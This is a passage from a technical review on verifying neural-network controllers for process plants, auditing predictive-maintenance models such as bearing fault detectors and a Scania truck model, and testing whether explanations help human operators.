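A barrier certificate removes the time limit by marking out a set of states that the loop can't leave. For the tank, this could be the band within 10 centimetres of the setpoint. From the edge of the band, the worst next error is $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.1$ metres, so the level is still inside. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the level stays in the band for as long as the assumptions hold.

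A Lyapunov certificate proves that the plant settles at its target. It is a quantity, such as the squared error $e^2$, that is zero at the target and decreases whenever the plant is away from it. With a steady inflow of 10 litres per second, $e^2$ drops by almost 10 per cent at every update, so the error shrinks towards zero.

For a neural controller, both certificates turn a claim about all future time into a check on a single step, which ordinary network verifiers can perform. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on setting up such checks. Finding a valid certificate for a complicated plant is the hard part. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate, while a verifier searches for states where the certificate fails and adds them to the training data. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) write in *Learning Certified Neural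 Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact checks of such certificates are hard to scale to plants with many variables and to deeper networks. Their method trains the controller and certificate together, so that bounds that take less computation are enough.

*Vancomycert* describes another approach, which splits the proof into two parts. Engineers first use a proof assistant to show that any controller that obeys certain limits keeps the plant safe indefinitely. They then use a network verifier to show that their particular network obeys those limits. This looks attractive for process plants because engineers who retrain the network have to repeat only the second step, not the difficult proof about the plant.

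### CERN's cooling tower

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed public attempt to verify a network on industrial control hardware. The network was designed for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A tower can run in ventilation mode with its fan on, in showering mode with the fan off, or in bypass mode. The controller has to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. Model predictive control (MPC) does this well but needs more memory and computing power than are available on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged industrial computer that runs this kind of equipment. CERN therefore trained a network to imitate the MPC. It takes three temperatures as input, has four hidden layers of eight units each, and chooses a mode and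 a fan speed. This version was preliminary, and CERN did not intend to put it into service.

The researchers checked six properties with three tools. PLCverif, developed at CERN, analyses the PLC program itself. Z3 is a general SMT solver, and nnenum is a specialised network verifier. Times are in seconds, and those in the first two rows are averages over several checks. A dash means that the tool could not check the property.

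| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller can select each mode | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Example inputs found |
| The controller can select each range of fan speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Example inputs found |
| Fan speed in ventilation mode stays at 60–100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | – | Violated |
| Higher temperatures do not end ventilation mode | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Violated |
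| The mode calculation does not overflow | 11 | – | – | Proved |
| Small input changes do not change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | – | Violated |

Two of the violations look like real faults. In ventilation mode, the network sometimes commanded a fan speed outside the permitted range. The researchers entered the three temperatures from this counterexample into a simulator of the PLC and saw the same behaviour. The network could also leave ventilation mode when all the temperatures rose, although hotter water needs more cooling. The last violation, in which two nearly identical inputs got different modes, was unavoidable because any controller that uses more than one mode must switch somewhere. These counterexamples are still useful because they show an engineer where the switches happen.

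PLCverif was usually the slowest tool but the only one that could check all six properties. It analyses the program that would run on the PLC, including arithmetic that might overflow. To use nnenum, the researchers had to translate the weights by hand, leave out the final mode calculation and split the network in two, because the tool accepted only one output. They recommend using PLCverif as far as possible, then a network verifier, and replaying the results in a simulator. They also tried α,β-CROWN but could not use it because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. These problems may be smaller now, since MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the tool from the 2026 version of the engineering software MATLAB.

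Brute force beat two of the three tools on this small network. The researchers rounded each temperature to a tenth of a degree and tested all 273,921 possible inputs in 288 seconds. For properties of a single step, this amounts to a proof as long as the PLC rounds its inputs the same way. The same test would take about three days if temperatures were rounded to hundredths of a degree.

The study did not verify the loop, so its results do not show that the water stays within its temperature limits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left that to future work. In their later review, Fink and colleagues explain that analysing the program directly, as PLCverif does, is unlikely to prove this for larger networks because the number of states to examine becomes enormous and calculations with decimal numbers require a lot of computation.

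### What the tools could handle in 2026

Two annual competitions track progress in verification. One of them, VNN-COMP, tests tools on one-step properties. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months by having Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write the software.

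The networks in the competition differ enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Adjustable numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The properties in the last row concern small changes to one image at a time, sometimes to a single pixel, so they do not show that tools can verify a plant controller with 138 million numbers. A safety certificate must hold over the plant's whole range of states, which is far harder to prove for a network of the same size. The free-form tank controller discussed earlier, with two inputs and 4,417 numbers, is only slightly larger than the biggest network in the cersyve benchmark.

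Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. These counts do not separate false proofs, which are dangerous, from false alarms, which can be checked by running the network. One entrant, SobolBox, can report a property as proved from sampling, and its developer acknowledges that such results are not sound. An auditor should therefore ask what kind of guarantee a tool gives and have a second tool confirm important proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so a limit proved with a margin of only a millionth may not hold in operation.

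The 2026 ARCH competition had four tools and 12 closed-loop benchmarks, none of them a process plant. Sasaki and colleagues report that the controllers had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The table gives some of the tools' times, in seconds, for controllers that meet their requirement according to at least one tool's analysis or appear to meet it in simulation.

| Task and period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
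|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance, 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Double pendulum stays within limits, 1 s | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude, 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training, 6 s | 412 | 135 | undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training, 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit, 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

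Training can make a controller much easier to verify, as the two robot rows show. Training the second robot's controller with whole sets of possible states instead of single points cut CORA's time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. An undecided result is not evidence that a controller is unsafe. For the spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its calculated set of reachable states grew too large to be useful, so CORA could not decide.

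All of these periods are short. The car's covers 50 decisions and the spacecraft's covers 40, while a controller that updates every 10 seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. For continuous processes, a barrier certificate is usually a better goal than a reachable set. The compressed-air controller is also a recurrent network, meaning it has a memory, and Fink and colleagues describe such networks as much harder to verify.

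The closest recent result for a process plant is *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), which uses a simulated chemical reactor held at constant temperature. It starts with robust MPC, which keeps enough margin to stay within limits despite disturbances of a stated size. A network is then trained to imitate the MPC, with a certified bound on how far the network's actions can differ from the MPC's. If the MPC's margin covers that difference, the MPC's guarantee also holds for the network. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 20.73 for the MPC, and neither broke a limit in the simulations. The guarantee applies within a set of starting states that the researchers estimated, so an auditor would want to know how they estimated it and whether the real reactor could leave it.

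### When the model or the requirement is wrong

The main objection to relying on such proofs is that the model of the plant or the written requirement may be wrong. For example, in the ARCH results, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation with the same network and equations of motion. Immrax assumed that the controller acts continuously, whereas the other three assumed that it updates every 0.05 seconds. Both analyses can be correct, and deciding which one applies requires knowing how the real controller runs.

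In other work, the model of the plant is itself learned. The drone benchmark in VNN-COMP replaces the drone's equations with a small network that approximates them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) identifies a plant's behaviour from recorded data, then trains and verifies a controller for it. If the learned model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real plant. This is a risk in emergencies if the recorded data contains none, because the model's predictions there are extrapolations.

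Mistakes in the requirements are just as easy to make. As printed, CERN's formula for the fan speed lacks a "not", so it requires the fan to always run outside its permitted range. It also uses a different number for ventilation mode than the next formula does. These may only be misprints, since the researchers confirmed the fault in the simulator, but a tool given the printed version would report correct behaviour as a violation. The formula for rising temperatures is also narrower than its description. It covers only temperatures above one chosen point, so proving it would not have shown that warming never ends ventilation mode at other temperatures. An auditor can catch such errors by testing each formula on a few cases with known answers, including at least one deliberate violation.

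Defenders of formal methods can answer part of the objection by proving that the limits hold in worse conditions than expected. In the tank example, an inflow 1 litre per second above normal can raise the level by 10 centimetres. A gauge that reads 5 centimetres low, or a network that deviates from the intended rule by half a litre per second, has the same effect as another half litre per second of inflow. Even if all three happen together, the level stays within 20 centimetres of the setpoint. Provided the valve can pass 18 litres per second, the level stays below the interlock until the combined error exceeds 8 litres per second. The proof therefore still applies to a plant that differs from the model, as long as the differences stay within that bound.

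The auditor can compare this margin with plant records. If the records show combined errors of up to 3 litres per second, a bound of 8 is reassuring, but a bound of 3.1 leaves almost no room for larger errors. A controller with a wider bound often has to operate further from the most profitable conditions, because it must tolerate larger disturbances. The tool may also fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

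Some errors don't fit within any such bound. If the level gauge freezes, as it did at Buncefield, the controller holds the outflow constant however high the level rises. A delay that the model leaves out can do similar damage. If measurements reached the tank's controller more than about 5 minutes late, the level would swing with growing amplitude, even though the proof, which assumed no delay, was correct. A level gauge is unlikely to be that slow, but some instruments that analyse chemical composition take minutes. The plant needs its independent interlock for these cases, and evidence from operation to show whether the proof's assumptions hold.

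The objection about the plant model mostly doesn't apply to one-step properties, because proving them doesn't require a plant model. Suppose a proof shows that the network commands at least 11 litres per second of outflow whenever the measured level is above 2.1 metres. The proof still holds if the pipes foul or the inflow doubles, although it doesn't show that this outflow will be enough. Counterexamples are also robust, because anyone can check one without trusting the tool that found it, by running the network on that input. CERN's engineers learned about the fan-speed fault from a counterexample before the network controlled anything, which would have justified the effort even if they had never completed a proof.

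## Checking models that predict equipment failure

Nobody can state which vibration readings mean that a pump will fail next month, so an auditor has to compare a failure model's predictions with what happened to real machines and check whether the basis for those predictions makes physical sense. With a controller, engineers can state which valve openings are acceptable when a tank is nearly full, so they can try to prove that the controller commands one of them.

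### Three tasks and few failures

For a pump with a vibration sensor on each bearing, fault detection means noticing that the pump no longer runs normally. Diagnosis means identifying the fault, such as a crack in a bearing's outer ring. Prognosis usually means estimating the pump's remaining useful life. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) defines remaining useful life as the time a machine is likely to run before it needs repair or replacement.

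Plants normally repair equipment before it breaks, so their records hold years of healthy operation and very few failures. A sensor may take thousands of readings during one failure, but they are all evidence about a single event. Researchers make up for the shortage with public datasets. Some come from laboratories that deliberately damaged bearings by drilling or electrical discharge. Another, NASA's C-MAPSS, comes from a simulator that runs jet engines to failure.

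The standard C-MAPSS score penalises late warnings more than early ones. If a model overestimates an engine's remaining life by $d$ operating cycles (negative for an underestimate), the penalty is

$$s(d) = \begin{cases} e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\ e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases}$$

Overestimating an engine's remaining life by 20 cycles adds 6.4 points to the penalty, while underestimating it by 20 adds 3.7. Overestimating it by 50 cycles adds 147. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained two networks on the same simulated engines. Their root-mean-square errors were almost the same, at 15.5 and 16.1 cycles, but their total penalties were 436 and 807. The second network must have overestimated remaining life more often or made a few very large errors.

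### Where a cracked bearing should show up

In a typical ball bearing, the inner ring turns with the shaft and the outer ring stays still. Each time a ball rolls over a crack in the outer ring, the machine receives a small knock. The knocks arrive at a frequency of

$$f = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the shaft's revolutions per second, $d$ the ball diameter, $D$ the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres and $\alpha$ the contact angle. The formula follows from the way the balls roll. A ball between a fixed surface and a moving one travels at half the moving surface's speed, so the balls circle the shaft a little less than half as fast as the shaft turns, and all $n$ of them pass the crack on each circuit.

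The SKF 6205 bearing appears in the most widely used public dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). It has nine balls of 7.94 mm on a circle of 39.04 mm, and a contact angle of zero. At 30 revolutions per second,

$$f = \frac{9}{2} \times 30 \times \left(1 - \frac{7.94}{39.04}\right) \approx 107.5 \text{ Hz}$$

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) lists 107.55 Hz for this dataset, and 162.45 Hz for a crack in the inner ring. These frequencies depend only on the bearing's geometry and speed, so engineers can use them to test an explanation without trusting the network.

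The knocks are hard to see in an ordinary spectrum because each one makes the surrounding metal ring at a much higher frequency. Engineers therefore trace the outline of the vibration, called its envelope, and look in the envelope's spectrum for peaks at 107.5 Hz and its multiples.

### Do the attributions fall on that frequency?

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, examined this question using three networks trained on raw vibration from bearings at Paderborn University. Ordinary attribution gives a score to each of 16,000 successive readings, which nobody can interpret. The researchers gave each network a fixed first step that rebuilds the vibration from its envelope spectrum, so they could score envelope frequencies without retraining the networks. They then measured the share of the total attribution that fell within 2 per cent of the outer-ring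 frequency or one of its harmonics. These bands cover less than 1 per cent of the spectrum, so they would receive less than 1 per cent of the attribution if it were spread evenly.

The networks learned from artificial damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The researchers tested them on real damage at that speed and at an unfamiliar 900 revolutions per minute. The table gives the percentage of faulty signals that each model caught, and the percentage that a simple rule caught. The rule raises an alarm when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the expected frequencies.

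| Model | Training faults | Real faults | Real faults, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 95.6 | 58.1 |
| LSTM network | 99.3 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Fully connected network | 99.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 |
| Envelope rule | 81.5 | 75.1 | 84.4 |

The three networks looked equally good in training, but their attribution shares differed. The convolutional network had the highest share and the fully connected network had the lowest, and their performance on real faults followed the same order. This is encouraging, though with only three networks the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

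Decker and colleagues report the average share of attribution that falls on the expected frequencies, not how many individual explanations passed. A pass mark would be hard to set because a low share can mean either that the network relies on something irrelevant or that the fault lacks the classic symptom. For all three networks, the share was much lower on faults that the envelope rule could not detect, even though the networks had classified those signals correctly. The auditor should therefore apply the test to faults that an engineer can see in the envelope, and set the pass mark in advance.

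*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to a pass rate, but for a different kind of evidence. Its network outputs both a diagnosis and a frequency, which software compares with the theoretical value for the diagnosed fault. On the Paderborn data, 79 per cent of fault diagnoses came with a frequency within 5 Hz of theory, and only 0.03 per cent of those diagnoses were wrong. When the gap exceeded 20 Hz, 15.31 per cent were wrong. Even among diagnoses with over 99 per cent confidence, errors were about 18 times as common when the gap was above 10 Hz, although this rests on 14 errors in total.

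The researchers trained the network to output the frequency, so it does not show how the network reached its diagnosis. Each input lasts 16 milliseconds, long enough for about 1.2 knocks, which is too short to time the interval between them. The researchers presume that the network infers the frequency from the shape of the signal. The check also fails for most missed faults, which are the errors a plant most needs to catch. The network called 182 faulty segments healthy, and for most of these it also gave a frequency close to the one it had learned for healthy bearings.

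Attribution to the right frequency does not prove the diagnosis either, because a recording of one fault can contain the frequency associated with another. *SHEP* reports that a CWRU recording of a damaged ball contains components at the outer-ring frequency. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers more to check by scoring both the rate of the knocks and the higher frequency at which the metal rings.

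### When the test bearing was also in training

The error rates reported in the frequency study are probably too low. Chen, Liu and colleagues cut each recording into segments that overlap by half, then divided the segments 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. Those exact proportions make it unlikely that they kept each bearing's segments together. If they didn't, many test segments share half their readings with a training segment.

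Data leakage occurs when a test contains information the model won't have in use. Every bearing vibrates in its own way because of small differences in manufacture and mounting. If bearing 7 has a cracked outer ring and appears in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising bearing 7, which won't help it detect a crack in a new bearing.

Earlier studies that moved to separate bearings saw accuracy fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 40–60 per cent. Part of that fall could have come from having fewer bearings left to train on. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled this out by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test set. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a signal with a given fault than to one without it, so guessing earns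 50 per cent. These are the averages for networks that took raw vibration as input:

| Dataset | Later part of the training recordings | Some or all bearings seen before, in another condition | New bearings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.2 |
| Paderborn | 98.6 | 86.9 | 54.3 |
| Ottawa | 99.9 | 90.2 | 87.3 |

For one CWRU network, the score for outer-ring faults fell from 100 to 53.9 per cent, barely better than guessing. The fall was smallest on the Ottawa data. In further tests, training on more bearings improved results even when the number of training samples stayed the same. Leakage can also make the wrong model look best. In a separate experiment on new CWRU bearings, a random forest using features designed by engineers scored 85 per cent, compared with 75 for the best neural network.

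Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that 17 divided their data in ways that allow leakage, while the other gave no details. A few studies report strong results using separate bearings for training and testing, including 98.3 per cent accuracy in the original Paderborn paper, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

An auditor should ask for the serial numbers of the bearings in the training and test sets, or for a split by sensor location or whole machine if the plant doesn't record serial numbers. Decker and colleagues tested their networks on real faults from bearings that were not in training, but they may not have done the same for healthy bearings. The dataset has only six healthy bearings, and the paper does not describe holding any of them back.

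### A Scania model that flags most healthy trucks

Testing a model on machines it was not trained on makes the test fair, but a single score can still hide what the model does. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) trained a model on 23,550 Scania trucks to predict failures of an unnamed engine component, and tested it on 5,045 others. The model puts each truck in a class from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail). *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024) assigns a cost to every error, ranging from an unnecessary component change to an unexpected breakdown on the road. Each cell below gives the number of test trucks, with the cost per truck in brackets.

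| True class | Put in 0 | Put in 1 | Put in 2 | Put in 3 | Put in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,756 (0) | 148 (7) | 4 (8) | 67 (9) | 2,928 (10) |
| 1 | 2 (200) | 1 (0) | 0 (7) | 1 (8) | 22 (9) |
| 2 | 2 (300) | 0 (200) | 0 (0) | 1 (7) | 12 (8) |
| 3 | 2 (400) | 0 (300) | 0 (200) | 0 (0) | 39 (7) |
| 4 | 8 (500) | 1 (400) | 0 (300) | 0 (200) | 51 (0) |

The model catches 51 of the 60 trucks in class 4, the most urgent class, but it also puts 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy trucks there. Of the 3,052 trucks it puts in class 4, only one in 60 belongs. Picking 3,052 trucks at random would have caught about 36 of the 60, so the model has some skill, but much less than the 51 catches alone suggest.

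The costs explain why so many false alarms are worthwhile. Leave out the middle classes and suppose that a truck has probability $p$ of being about to fail. Putting it in class 4 costs $10(1-p)$ on average, and putting it in class 0 costs $500p$. The alarm is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{10}{510} \approx 2\%$$

In the test set, 1.2 per cent of trucks are in class 4, so a truck only has to be somewhat riskier than average to justify an alarm. Scania's earlier dataset on air pressure systems uses the same costs of 10 for a false alarm and 500 for a missed failure, according to *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024).

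Multiplying the number of trucks in each cell by that cell's cost per truck and adding the results gives 37,733, of which 30,951 comes from healthy trucks. The total is the lowest in the paper's comparison with earlier studies. The last two rows below add policies that need no model.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 |
| Zhong and Wang | 39,123 |
| Parton and colleagues | 47,612 |
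| Carpentier and colleagues | 49,671 |
| Put every truck in class 4 | 49,671 |
| Put every truck in class 0 | 56,100 |

The score listed for Carpentier and colleagues is exactly what a model would get by marking every truck as about to fail. The winning model's cost is 24 per cent lower than that. It beats the second-place model by 1,390, which is less than the cost of missing three urgent trucks, so the ranking of the top two is weak evidence of which is better.

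The result also depends on costs that may differ for other fleets. If every false or premature alarm cost 1.6 times as much (16 instead of 10 for the most common kind), it would be cheaper to ignore this model and wait for breakdowns, and if these alarms cost a third as much, it would be cheaper to service every truck. Dimidov and colleagues note that the false alarms turn the policy into a kind of preventive maintenance. They also call such models "highly effective" at detecting imminent failures, which is hard to reconcile with a 60 per cent false-alarm rate.

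Their SHAP results also cast doubt on the model, because the most influential input was the time of the truck's last reading, and low to medium values pushed the prediction towards imminent failure. One would expect the opposite for a part that wears out. A likely reason is that a failed truck's training record stops at the repair while a healthy truck's record runs on, so the model can identify failed trucks by their short records. The class frequencies fit this explanation, since 8.5 per cent of training trucks are in class 4, seven times the share in the test set. An auditor should ask the researchers to retrain without this input.

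A fleet could reasonably use the model to help decide which trucks to inspect first. A flag does not establish that a truck is about to fail, and skipping trucks the model classified as healthy is also risky, because 8 of those 1,770 trucks were in class 4. The operator should supply its own costs and compare the model with its existing service schedule. If a breakdown could injure someone, the safety analysis should cover that risk, because the cost matrix, which treats a missed failure as equal in cost to 50 needless workshop visits, was not designed to do so.

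### Attributions that change after retraining

An explanation of a prediction made from sensor data can stay stable in one test and change in another. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to score each sensor reading from the last 30 cycles of simulated engines. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. Occlusion blanks out a few readings at a time and records the change in the prediction. The third uses attention weights, which determine how heavily a Transformer network weighs each moment.

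When the researchers added 5 per cent noise to the inputs, the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.98 for all three methods. When they retrained the same type of network from a different random start, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. After a routine retraining, a technician could therefore see different sensors ranked as most important for the same engine, even if the predictions were about as accurate as before.

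They also blanked out the 20 per cent of readings that each method ranked highest. This moved the predicted life by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients, 35 for occlusion and 13 for attention, and they conclude that nobody should use attention weights to identify a faulty sensor. The ranking is plausible, but the attention figure comes from a different network, so the gap partly reflects the difference between the networks. An auditor should also check how far the prediction moves when a random 20 per cent of readings is missing.

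SHAP explanations of sensor data also depend on the background set. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one fixed sample from each of four datasets ten times, changing only the background set. The explanations from KernelSHAP, a common method, varied the most, while those from methods that score groups of readings together were steadier. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing inputs, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement is evidence about the methods themselves only if it remains after these checks.

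### Readable models and rules

Readable models avoid some of this instability because the explanation comes from the calculation that produced the prediction. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees to monitor the compressed-air unit of a Porto metro train. Software follows each tree's path to its prediction and writes a message, such as a warning of an air leak in the dryer, that lists the sensors with abnormal readings. The best version reached 99.62 per cent accuracy.

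The dataset behind that figure contains three failures, each of a different kind. The model predicts each sample's label, then receives the true label before predicting the next sample, which comes from the same event moments later. In service, those labels would not be available in the two hours before a breakdown, because nobody would yet know it was coming. When each failure began, the model had received no examples of that kind, so it could not have identified it. The accuracy mostly shows that the model can recognise more of an event once someone has labelled the start. A fair test would need several failures of each kind, with whole events held back from training.

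The explanations are also less complete than they look. The best version combines 50 trees and 336 calculated features, too many for anyone to read as a whole. The software that ranks the features counts only tests where the reading was above a threshold. An air leak often lowers the pressure, but the ranking would leave out a test satisfied by low pressure.

Neuro-symbolic methods combine a network with explicit rules or logic. Hamilton and Ali argue that engineers can use these rules to test the network, since a violation suggests either a bug or a mistake in the engineers' own knowledge. In one railway example that García-Méndez and colleagues cite, a network detects anomalies and a separate algorithm learns rules to describe them. Like a decision tree fitted to a controller, those rules are useful only insofar as they match the network's behavior. A rule that is used to make the decision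 gives stronger evidence, but Hamilton and Ali warn that purely rule-based systems tend to be inaccurate, raise many false alarms and need constant upkeep.

The Paderborn results suggest that a plant might gain from using both the envelope rule and the convolutional network. At the unfamiliar speed, the rule caught 84 per cent of faulty signals and the network caught 58 per cent. But 99 per cent of the network's alarms were correct, compared with 66 per cent of the rule's. A plant could act at once on the network's alarms and send a technician to measure the bearings that only the rule flags. The plant would first have to test the rule with a fixed threshold, because Decker and colleagues used each dataset's labels to choose the best threshold for it.

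## Testing whether explanations help operators and inspectors

A technician who receives a failure warning has to decide whether to open the machine, and an explanation is useful if it improves that decision. Checking that a model's attributions fall on a bearing's fault frequency doesn't show whether the decision improves, and neither does asking people which explanation they like.

A plant can measure the effect of explanations directly. For the model that estimates pipe wall thickness, engineers can collect 200 old estimates for pipes that technicians later measured. They randomly assign half the inspectors to see only the estimates and the other half to see the same estimates with explanations, and every inspector decides which pipes to measure. The engineers then count how often each group rejects correct estimates (under-reliance) and accepts wrong ones (over-reliance). An explanation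 that simply makes inspectors more trusting reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so it would look like a success in a test without wrong estimates.

If half the estimates are wrong, inspectors will notice and trust the model less than they would at work. It is better to give each inspector only a few wrong estimates and to vary them between inspectors, so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of pipes.

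### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 56 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug judged photographs of circuit boards. The analysis covers 48 of the workers, because six ran out of time and two approved every board. Each worker saw the same 200 photographs, 28 of which showed a defect, and an AI quality score from 0 to 100 for each one. The instructions explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions, with either the AI score alone or the score and a heatmap.

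The table gives average percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items passed and the share of bad items caught.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct AI scores followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
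| Wrong AI scores overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The heatmaps did not slow anyone down. Workers took about 5 seconds per board and radiologists about 10 seconds per X-ray in both groups.

For the factory workers, the heatmap reduced both kinds of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in balanced accuracy is 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real. The last row of the table is weaker evidence. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The percentages in that row match accepting 15 of 110 wrong scores without the heatmap and 4 of 130 with it. All of these decisions concern the same five photographs, and the heatmap may happen to have been clear on those.

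Most of the gain came from boards that the AI had judged correctly. With the heatmap, each worker made about ten fewer mistakes on those boards, and only about half a mistake fewer on the five that the AI had misjudged. Workers who saw only the score kept overruling the AI, although it was more accurate than they were, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent on its own. Workers with the heatmap did about as well as the AI on average. Senoner and colleagues argue that workers still add something, because 73 per cent of those with heatmaps beat the AI, and because dust or a change in lighting can always cause new AI errors that a person may catch.

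The researchers expected heatmaps to help because experts could compare them with what they know about the product. But when the researchers repeated the task with people recruited online, who had no such knowledge, balanced accuracy still rose by 6.3 points. The heatmap may work mainly by showing people where to look. Adding a group that sees the heatmap without the score would help test this.

The radiologists' results are more worrying for a plant. With heatmaps, they followed more of the correct scores but overruled fewer of the wrong ones. The AI was wrong on only five X-rays, so the increase in over-reliance could be chance. If the increase is real, heatmaps led each radiologist to make about 4.4 fewer needless corrections and accept about 0.35 more wrong scores per 50 X-rays. At those rates, an explanation is worth having only if accepting a wrong output is less than about 13 times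 as bad as rejecting a correct one. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, so the extra trust may have done little harm. For a model that decides which pipes to leave unmeasured, a wrong output could mean a leak, which may be far worse than 13 unnecessary measurements.

Both experiments differed from a normal working day. In each, 14 per cent of the images showed a problem, which Senoner and colleagues acknowledge is more than these experts usually see. The factory test was also short, taking about 17 minutes at 5 seconds a board.

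### Using an explanation to find a cause

Engineers also use explanations to work out why a process goes wrong. This use needs a different test, because engineers can change the process and see whether it improves.

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, used explanations of a model's predictions to study yield, the share of chips that pass the final test, at a Hitachi ABB semiconductor factory in Switzerland. They had records of 1,197 production batches, with 3,614 measurements across 200 process steps. They trained the model to predict yield on 957 of the batches and kept the other 240 for evaluation. They then used SHAP to find the steps that contributed most to variation in yield. These were an implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon, and an etching step. In both, the SHAP attributions suggested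 that some machines performed worse than others.

The factory then split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and sent the groups through different combinations of machines. Yields are on a scale where 0 is the worst batch in the records and 100 is the best.

| Implantation machine | Worst etching machine | Recommended etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Recommended | 50.6 | 86.0 |

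The wafers went through identical machines at every other step, so the large differences are good evidence that the choice of machine matters. The company's experts also suggested physical causes. The loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched wafers at four positions, and the poor implantation machines shed particles.

The headline result, a 21.7 per cent cut in yield loss, is less certain. It compares the best group with the historical average yield of 82.1 per cent. The difference is about 4 points, which is small next to the usual standard deviation between batches of 12.3 points. Hitachi ABB later used the method on another product, and yield loss fell by 51.3 per cent. That figure compares the months before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

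SHAP ranked the implantation step as more important than the etching step, yet changing the etching machine helped almost four times as much. The factory had used the poor implantation machines more often, so they accounted for more of the variation in the records. An engineer should therefore use the ranking to decide what to investigate, not to predict how much each repair will gain. The method also can't find a cause that never varied. If an oven has always been too hot, the records contain no batch from a cooler oven for comparison.

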